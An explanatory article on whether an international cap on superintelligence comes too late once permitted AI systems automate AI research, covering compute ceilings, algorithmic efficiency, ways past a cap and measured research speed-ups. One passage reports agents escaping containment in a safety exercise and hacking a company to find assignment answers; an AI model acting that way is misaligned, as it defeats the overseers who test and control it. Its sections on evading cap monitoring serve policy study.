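# Recursive self-improvement and whether a cap on superintelligence comes too late

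## What a superintelligence cap is and why it may come too late

A superintelligence cap is an international limit on AI development that is meant only to prevent superintelligence and leaves weaker systems legal. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so a single system would be a better chemist than the best chemist and a better lawyer than the best lawyer. No developer has announced such a system and no cap is in force, but since late 2025 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have called for one.

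One objection to a cap on superintelligence is that it may come too late, because an AI system can fall well short of superintelligence and still be very good at AI research. If companies may lawfully run thousands of copies of a system that the cap allows (a permitted system) and set them all to work on its successor, the step from the last legal system to the first illegal one might take only months, and governments might learn of it only after it is over. How realistic this is depends on a few quantities that need to be defined.

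### Compute, efficiency and research done by machines

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well on a huge body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation such as 3.2 times 1.7. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A person doing one calculation a second would need about nine million times the age of the universe to finish. Training at this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find, so people who design AI treaties like to write their limits in FLOP.

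A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, relative to a reference date. It works like fuel economy. A car that burns half as much fuel per kilometre travels twice as far on the same tank. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. If a developer stays at 10²⁴ FLOP but finds methods eight times as efficient as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but an inspector who counts only training FLOP would see no change.

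Automated AI research is research and engineering on AI systems, done by AI systems. For example, an engineer might leave an AI system to write training code, run trials overnight and discard the failures. The term covers everything from fixing a bug to deciding what the laboratory should study next year, and much of the dispute is about how far along that range AI has progressed. The computing power used for trials is called experiment compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used for a model's final training run.

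Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and train their own successors, which then do the same. In a slower version of this process, machinists use a lathe to cut parts for a more exact lathe, then use that one to make the next. Full recursive self-improvement would have no human in the machinist's role. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does AI research. At first, it may look much like ordinary progress. The speed-up factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace before AI contributed much to the research. If one year now brings the progress that used to take two, the factor is 2.

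### Who wants superintelligence prohibited

The best-known demand for a cap on superintelligence is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. A forum member, plex (2025), reposted the wording the same day in *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that stays in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.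 The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

The signatories' worries range from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. Most of these worries rest on the belief that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. The institute also published a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people who dislike the lack of rules or have no opinion have not said they oppose superintelligence.

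In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for turning the demand into a treaty. Nuclear weapons do nothing until a person decides to use them, he says, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. He sees no technical fix coming, because engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, and understand little of what results. Even if a scientist solved the problem, he argues, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution, so the ban must cover everyone.

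He also thinks governments could enforce it. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, which depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The data centres that train large models draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, countries in the treaty could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence work. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

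In the June article, Miotti expects algorithms to improve and chips to get smaller and more efficient, and he concedes that within a few years superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. He offers this as a reason to hurry. But unless a treaty has a rule about algorithms, they would keep improving after it was signed, and monitoring would keep getting harder. The objection to the cap is largely this same concession, with the added claim that progress would be faster because the AI systems the cap permits would be doing the improving.

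Advocates define superintelligence differently. The institute's press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The preamble to the Statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at *essentially all* cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition years before the second. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill the two US lawmakers introduced in September 2026, sets a still lower threshold of matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize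 today's AI* (2026) argues that this already covers today's leading models, since the sponsors themselves have described those models as able to automate research. The bill is national and sets a much lower threshold, so it is not a superintelligence cap in the sense used here.

### Why aim only at the endpoint

Most people who want superintelligence prohibited would like to keep the rest of AI. The signatories whom Hardin quotes ask for tools that cure diseases and help with energy and education, and the actor Stephen Fry argues that getting the most from AI does not require superintelligence. A cap that prohibits only superintelligence lets them keep these benefits. Hospital scan readers, translation apps and coding assistants stay legal, including next year's better versions.

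Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, propose a stricter plan. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and restrict research on better algorithms, but people could keep using existing models. The researchers admit that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A government that signs a superintelligence cap makes none of these sacrifices on the day it signs.

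Signatures might therefore be easier to get. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state gains from letting anyone build a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. This is plausible for a government that already believes superintelligence is uncontrollable. But a government that thinks it could control superintelligence, or that the first country to build it wins, would be giving up a great deal by agreeing. So far, support has come more from legislators than from governments. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the US and the UK, but at the United Nations that same month President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

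*The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) takes the rescue of the ozone layer as a precedent. The precedent shows the appeal of a narrow ban, since states phased out a family of chemicals and people kept their refrigerators. But refrigerators don't help anyone invent new chemicals that destroy ozone, so the comparison breaks down if AI that stays legal can help people develop the banned kind.

### Good's machine

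In 1965, Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described how machines might take over the work of inventing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

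Good's loop starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which is a superintelligence under another name, so a cap that held would keep the loop from starting. The modern worry is a loop that starts with a much less capable system. Scher and colleagues describe one that begins when AI systems can automate AI research and could then produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. A system could start this loop while being mediocre at chemistry and very bad at law. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt progress before any system can automate AI research, a point well short of superintelligence.

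The organisers of the Statement have moved in the same direction. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Brakel (2026) said governments should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. These are process limits, meaning rules on how developers make AI rather than on the finished system. Neither Aguirre nor Brakel has said that a prohibition on superintelligence would fail without such limits, but asking for both suggests that they do not want to rely on the prohibition alone.

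### The objection in four premises

Set out as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. Permitted systems can do most AI research.
2. Their work speeds up AI progress greatly.
3. That progress reaches superintelligence without a visible breach of the cap.
4. Governments react more slowly than that.

If all four premises are true, the cap comes too late. Each could be false on its own, and the following sections test them in order, beginning with the ways past the line. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41% (0.8⁴). That is probably lower than the argument suggests when its premises are run together as one story, but it is far too high to dismiss if the outcome is as bad as the signatories of the Statement fear. If any premise is false, this objection to the cap fails, but a state could still cheat or never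 sign.

The first premise is hard to assess because of the word "most". If AI systems did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. If AI systems did half the work, the limit would be two times. The work left to people therefore limits the speedup, and it may be the hardest part. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that AI has improved most at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward success. This does not mean that AI has improved as much at choosing which question to study, or at seeing that an approach has failed.

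The second premise could be false even if the first is true, because researchers wait for experiments as well as for code. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, as it may be, adding researchers won't speed up progress. There is some evidence of a speed-up, however. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. Whether a factor of two counts as "greatly" depends especially on whether each gain makes the next one easier to find.

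The third premise is that inspectors may not be able to see the progress that leads to superintelligence. Miotti's case for enforcement relies entirely on things that are large and physical, and a better algorithm is neither. A defender of the cap can correctly reply that it also forbids a superintelligent successor, however it was built, but this helps only if somebody notices it in time. The premise would fail if the last stretch to superintelligence still took an enormous training run, or if algorithms stopped improving before then.

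The fourth premise compares the time left with the reaction time. The time left runs from the first clear warning to the moment a system passes the line that the cap was meant to hold. The reaction time is how long governments need to notice the warning, confirm it, agree on a response and enforce it. A warning is useful if governments can react in the time left, and even slow governments can do so if AI develops slowly enough. In the summer of 2026 governments had something like a clear warning. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By 21 September, as Aguirre recounts, 22 countries had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. That is quick for diplomacy, but a declaration is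 still some way from enforcement.

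## Listing the ways past the cap

How a developer could get past a superintelligence cap depends on what the cap measures. Inspectors need something they can count or test, and the word "superintelligence" doesn't specify what that is. Governments can limit the size of each training run, limit a developer's total compute, or ban systems with certain capabilities.

### What each form measures, and when

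A run ceiling limits the number of operations used to train any one model. The developer declares a run before starting it, and inspectors compare the declaration with what the chips do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour compute thresholds partly because nobody needs to know in advance what the model will be able to do. A regulator can step in before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

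The cap needs a rule for what counts toward a training run's total. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, proposes a strict one. The total includes any later fine-tuning (extra training on narrower material) and the computing used to prepare the model's data. If a small model learns from a larger one's answers, as often happens, the larger model's training counts too. The training of discarded trial models does not count.

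A developer ceiling limits all the compute that one company or state commands, whatever the purpose. Hardware is the easiest thing to measure, because inspectors can count chips and multiply by their speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). FLOP without the "/s" is the total number of operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals cite 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a limit for a cluster of chips. A developer at that limit would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10²⁸ FLOP, and could run nothing else in the meantime.

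Inspectors can check hardware at any time, even before anyone plans a training run. A ceiling on a developer's compute also covers experiments and the chips that run finished models, which a ceiling on training runs does not. But the same chips are used to analyze hospital scans and answer customers' questions, so a ceiling low enough to be effective would restrict uses that supporters of a superintelligence cap want to keep.

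A capability ban prohibits systems based on what they can do. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for one, since it names a kind of system and sets no numerical limit. To enforce such a ban, inspectors have to test the system itself, which they can't do until it is at least partly trained.

Drafters can combine these forms. Aguirre, for instance, pairs his run ceiling with a limit on how fast a finished system may run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and observed that such agreements rely largely on controlling hardware, so some form of compute limit is the natural case to examine.

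### A cap at 10²⁸ FLOP

Suppose that governments agree to cap each training run at 10²⁸ FLOP when the best models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, and that superintelligence would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms.

The figure for the best models rests on outside estimates. Developers often don't state their training compute plainly, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, so the research group works out many of the figures in its database itself. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. The post adds that Epoch AI's long-run trend points to roughly the same number, but it found no reliable estimate. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower, and newer models may have used more.

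The 10³⁰ figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scher and colleagues give this same ignorance as a reason for setting their limits very low. If the true requirement were below 10²⁸ FLOP, the cap would allow superintelligence from the day it came into force, and if it were 10³³, the cap would leave a very wide margin. The objection is worth arguing about at 10³⁰, which lies between these cases.

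Chips make these sizes easier to picture. The H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, does very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Training run | FLOP | H100 chips needed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Best current model | 10²⁷ | 32,000 |
| Largest run the cap allows | 10²⁸ | 320,000 |
| Superintelligence with today's algorithms (assumed) | 10³⁰ | 32 million |

The chip counts assume that every chip works at full speed all year, which no real run achieves. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each matched an H100, the run in the last row would take all of them about nineteen months.

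### The successor is under the cap too

A defender of this cap can answer that somebody still has to train the successor, whoever designs it. Even if a thousand copies of a permitted system write superb training code, turning that code into a new model takes chips, inspectors know where the chips are, and a run above 10²⁸ FLOP is illegal. Having more or better researchers changes none of this. If superintelligence takes 10³⁰ FLOP, the run would also need more chips than the world has, so it would be hard to hide.

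Once the cap is in force and developers have reached it, each generation of machines has to beat the last without using more computing. This is the strongest reply to the objection that a cap comes too late, and it defeats the simplest version, in which clever machines build cleverer ones until nobody can stop them. Good's 1965 argument did not consider such a limit.

Recursive self-improvement may still offer a way past the cap, just as better engineers can get more speed from a racing engine whose size is limited by the rules. The objection that the cap comes too late depends on one of three things happening. Better algorithms could make superintelligence possible within the cap, a model could improve without any run that the cap covers, or permitted systems could help a developer or a state prepare a run that breaks the cap.

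### Better algorithms

The cap limits training compute, which is only one of the two factors in effective compute. At the ceiling, the example works out like this:

10²⁸ FLOP × algorithmic efficiency = 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute

If today's algorithmic efficiency is 1, developers reach superintelligence when it gets to 100. A superintelligence trained with 10²⁸ FLOP is permitted if the only rule is a ceiling on the compute used in each training run. Developers can also first increase ordinary training compute tenfold, which might give them a model that is a much better AI researcher than today's.

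The ceiling would probably do little to slow the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what fraction of a catalogue of past innovations researchers could have developed under a given cap, either on total operations or on hardware. It finds that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though caps at some levels may slow it. This method could understate the effect of a cap, because an innovation that fits under it might still have taken longer to find if researchers could not try it at full scale. That hardly matters at 10²⁸ FLOP, because the ceiling is ten times the size of the best current model in the example and trials are usually smaller than final runs.

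Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that if the most capable systems followed the same pattern, his own proposed limit on computation would not stay useful for long.

The weak point of this route is that researchers measure efficiency on abilities that models already have, by estimating how much compute it now takes to match an older model. The objection depends on the same saving applying to an ability that no model has reached, and it may not. Some skills might need a very large model however good the training method is. In that case, a hundredfold efficiency gain on last year's tests would not bring the compute needed for superintelligence down to 10²⁸ FLOP.

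### Gains without a covered run

A developer can improve a finished model in several ways. Post-training trains it further, for example on problems whose answers a computer can check. Tools let it search the web or run its own code. Longer reasoning lets it use more operations on each question. Many copies can also work on parts of the same job. Of these, only post-training uses training compute, and a loosely written treaty might count post-training as a separate run.

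For example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and then post-train it with another 2 × 10²⁷. If the treaty counts the runs separately, both are legal. Under Aguirre's rules, the model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is over the cap.

His rules become stricter still when AI does the research. A model's total includes every computation that could have affected the result, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The exemption for discarded trials applies when people do the discarding. Read literally, a laboratory run entirely by AI could never restart the count. Suppose a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP designs a successor that takes another 4 × 10²⁷. The successor's total is 8 × 10²⁷, and a third generation of the same size would reach 1.2 × 10²⁸ and be illegal, even if the design work used no compute. Recursive self-improvement would therefore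 reach the cap quickly. But one person making a "significant" change somewhere in the chain might reset the count, and inspectors would struggle to judge what is significant.

Tools, longer reasoning and extra copies don't add to a model's total training compute. Aguirre deals with them by limiting a system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He estimates that a model of the GPT-4 generation needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text at human speed, so the limit would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies running at that speed. Larger models need more operations per word, so fewer copies would fit. But Aguirre thinks that many systems at human-expert level, running fast and in parallel, would probably amount to a superintelligence.

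The copies don't have to be superintelligent as a group for this route to matter. If working together makes them better at AI research, they will find better algorithms sooner, which brings the required factor of 100 closer. A sceptic could still doubt that the group would be superintelligent, because 10,000 competent chemists do not add up to one great chemist and copies of one model share the same blind spots. This seems right for weak models, and it may hold for quite strong ones.

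### Help with breaking the cap

A permitted system that can help plan and engineer a legal training run can also help with an illegal one. In the example, this is of little use to a cheat with today's algorithms, because the illegal run would need more chips than exist. The danger grows as algorithms improve. At fifty times today's efficiency, an illegal run would need only 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is twice the cap and equal to about 640,000 H100s running for a year.

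It is uncertain whether anyone could collect that many chips unseen. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belong to owners in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. This count overstates the risk, because not all of these chips are in secret facilities and a run needs its chips connected to one another. They also note that smaller facilities leave fewer traces, partly because they employ fewer people. A laboratory of any size where AI does most of the work would also employ few people, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

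A state could also break the cap openly. It could prepare lawfully for years, using permitted systems for much of the preparation, and then expel the inspectors. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses such a breakdown in a March 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for holding back AI development for safety. He suggests that treaty members might build approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that each member knows the others could stop it. He admits that this kind of enforcement risks war.

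Carlsmith thinks algorithm research is harder to monitor than data centre construction. The United States might become confident that China is building no new data centres, yet have little idea whether it is secretly working on better algorithms. Using an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, he calculates that a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. He expects a pause to slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would work on it with less compute, but says automated AI research could speed it up. How well a superintelligence cap works depends heavily on which effect is larger.

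### Why a capability ban fails differently

In principle, a capability ban closes all three routes, because it makes a superintelligent system illegal however it was produced. But the ban comes too late, because a company learns what its model can do by testing it, and by then the company already has the model.

Anthropic had already trained Claude Mythos Preview when it decided not to make the model generally available, because of what it called a "large increase in capabilities". It gave the model instead to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. This was a sensible response to a model that its developer could still lock away. But if a treaty had set its cap between that model and the previous one, Anthropic would have crossed it before tests could show that it had. People who want a ban on superintelligence doubt that anyone could lock one away after building it. Aguirre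 adds that once a system has been built at great cost, there is pressure to use it and a temptation to steal it.

Small updates make the line even harder to find. A laboratory might improve its model every week, by so little that test scores barely move, and after a year have a system clearly better than the best humans at nearly everything. A regulator who wanted to stop the laboratory at week 31 would have to explain why week 30 was fine, even though the two models looked much alike. Under a run ceiling, the regulator would only have to add up FLOP. Campaigners' competing definitions of superintelligence would give the laboratory further grounds to dispute the decision.

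Governments could leave a margin by setting the ban at a test score well short of superintelligence, although this turns the ban into a lower cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using tests to keep a compute limit up to date. When a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators would lower the limit. An expert panel would meet regularly to do this. They cite the EU AI Act, which already lets the European Commission change its FLOP thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. This would help against better algorithms if they arrive gradually. But the panel learns about a gain in efficiency only from a model already trained, so it would respond to a sudden large gain as late as a regulator enforcing a capability ban.

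### Where restraint should begin

People who want limits on AI have to reason about where to stop without anyone knowing at what level it becomes uncontrollable.

Aguirre would stop early, before AI outdoes human experts, a point he pictures as a set of gates. He writes that AI able to compete with ordinary people at many intellectual tasks arrived at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the real threshold might be the next generation or the one after that. He expects each step to be harder to undo than the last, because deployed systems spread and the race between developers intensifies. He thinks waiting would give up relatively little, because AI on this side of the gates can deliver nearly everything people want from the technology, and any remaining benefits will still be there if humanity later decides to go on. That last claim is the most doubtful, since Aguirre grants that cures would come more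 slowly, and patients who die before a cure arrives cannot benefit from it later.

His hard limit was 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any model had used when he proposed it. If the estimate for Mythos Preview is right, the best models reached that limit within about two years. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP is ten times higher.

Aguirre reserves the hard limits for superintelligence. Under licence, he would let developers build some systems just below it that combine high capability, autonomy and generality. Developers would be liable for any harm these systems cause, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. He accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent such systems unless it is quite low, yet he also says they could design better versions of themselves. His defence against the objection therefore rests largely on licensing and the fear of lawsuits. He says in a note that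 it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but he doesn't explain how to enforce this.

Carlsmith wants governments to "build the brakes" first, so that they can stop development if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Developers would then have to meet safety standards before each new stage, and the limits on compute would tighten as algorithms improved. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine a single pause at a fixed line. He expects compute controls among a large group of countries to work for at least a few years, and possibly a fair bit longer, but not for decades, mainly because countries cannot verify each other's algorithm research.

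He also offers a rough way of judging when a delay is worthwhile. In each year without safe superintelligence, people die whom it might have saved, and other threats to civilisation remain. He puts an individual's average risk of death at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year. On those numbers, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation doesn't give a FLOP figure at which to start, but it suggests that a fixed line is a poor guide, because the value of a delay depends on how much safety each extra year adds.

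Carlsmith points out a weakness in his staged approach. Before approving the next stage, somebody has to read the developer's safety evidence, which may be full of trade secrets. A national regulator can keep those secrets. An international body would have staff from rival countries, so the United States, for example, would assume that China had its algorithms as soon as it submitted them. Leaked algorithms would also let secret projects get past the cap with less compute. A superintelligence cap with a single line requires far fewer such disclosures, but only because nobody examines what developers do below the line.

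## Measuring how much AI research AI already does

The objection to a superintelligence cap starts from the claim that permitted systems can do most AI research. The cap would allow every AI system now in use, so today's systems offer a first test of that claim. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Taken at face value, these range from an eightfold gain to no gain, partly because the companies count different things. Lines of code are easy to count but a poor guide to research. The speed-up factor is what matters for a cap, and it is much harder to measure.

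### Claude at work inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code merged at the company. Its share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a version that could run code as well as suggest it. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

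Anthropic repeats a better test of skill with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

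The figure of 52 depends on how slow the starting code was, so it doesn't measure the speed-up in real training runs. The comparison with the human is more reliable because both had the same task. But AI should do especially well at this sort of task, because someone else has set the goal and a computer can check every attempt within minutes.

In April 2026 Anthropic also tried its models on a more open-ended problem. It asked a team of agents (copies of Claude that work through a task on their own) to investigate a question from safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined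 running time, for about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The second limitation is serious because much of the difficulty in AI research is finding ideas that still work at full size.

Favaro and Clark also looked for signs of research judgement. They collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only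 about 20% of the time.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic did not explain what the question was or how long people spent answering it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse choice of answers.

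There are good reasons to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. AI has improved a great deal since, and METR (2026) estimated in a February update that returning developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are statistically consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tend to drop out of a trial that sometimes forbids it. Surveys therefore probably overstate the effect and trials probably understate it, leaving a wide gap between them.

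### From eight times the code to less than twice the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much research Anthropic's extra code might have bought. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. The rest is thinking, designing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median answer among people he asked. His simplest model, a standard one in economics called Cobb-Douglas, multiplies the two kinds of work together and raises each to the power of its share of the time:

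research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. Kwa calls this the researcher uplift, meaning how much more one person gets done.

The formula depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, so Kwa tried different assumptions about this. If extra code is nearly useless without more of everything else, researchers would code less, perhaps 17% of the time, and spend more time on other work. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast, and they would get 2.75 times as much done overall. If code replaces other work easily, researchers would spend 95% of their time coding, at only about 4 times the old speed, and would get 3.1 times as much done. The two results are close partly by luck, because the formula is least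 sensitive to this assumption when code output grows about 7.4 times, which is near the eightfold growth used here.

The uplift estimate is much more sensitive to what the extra code is like. AI probably helps most with the routine code that matters least, and when Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same work. In METR's early trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has also become 1.83 times as long for the same work, the true increase in output is about 4.4 times and the uplift is 1.8 to 2.1.

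Some of the new code hardly matters. Kwa says that people at METR now build web pages and project diagrams that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. He also suspects that people write extra code because doing it with AI is fun. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) distinguishes between how much faster AI makes a task and how much more value a person creates with it. Building a dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day is a huge gain in speed, but it creates little value if nobody needed the dashboard.

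The last step goes from one researcher to the whole laboratory. Research needs experiment compute as well as people, and a researcher who works twice as fast still waits for the same chips. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of Mythos Preview's training compute appeared above:

research speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. The table shows how Kwa's corrections reduce the eightfold figure. The last row applies Greenblatt's rule to the lowest of Kwa's ranges.

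| What grows | Times as much |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 |
| Work per researcher, if coding was half the job | 2.8 |
| The same, if AI helps less with important code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, if AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Research as a whole, with no extra compute | 1.4 to 1.5 |

The table leaves out any speedup from AI on the other half of the job. If AI makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, the first estimate of the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central guess for the uplift is about 2.5, which by Greenblatt's rule makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

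Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. He assumed throughout that coding was half the job, which is an obvious assumption to question. If coding took only a third of a researcher's time before AI, eight times the code gives an uplift of exactly 2, even before any corrections. A commenter on the forum copy of Kwa's analysis wrote that their team can now test more product ideas in code, and test them faster, but finds good ones about as often as before. If AI research works like that, more code mostly produces more failed experiments.

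### Eleven weeks of METR at Anthropic

The speed-up factor can also be estimated from how fast the finished models improve, without looking at the code. The fullest attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), training compute, headcount and AI use.

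METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited the review while preparing to sell shares to the public. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

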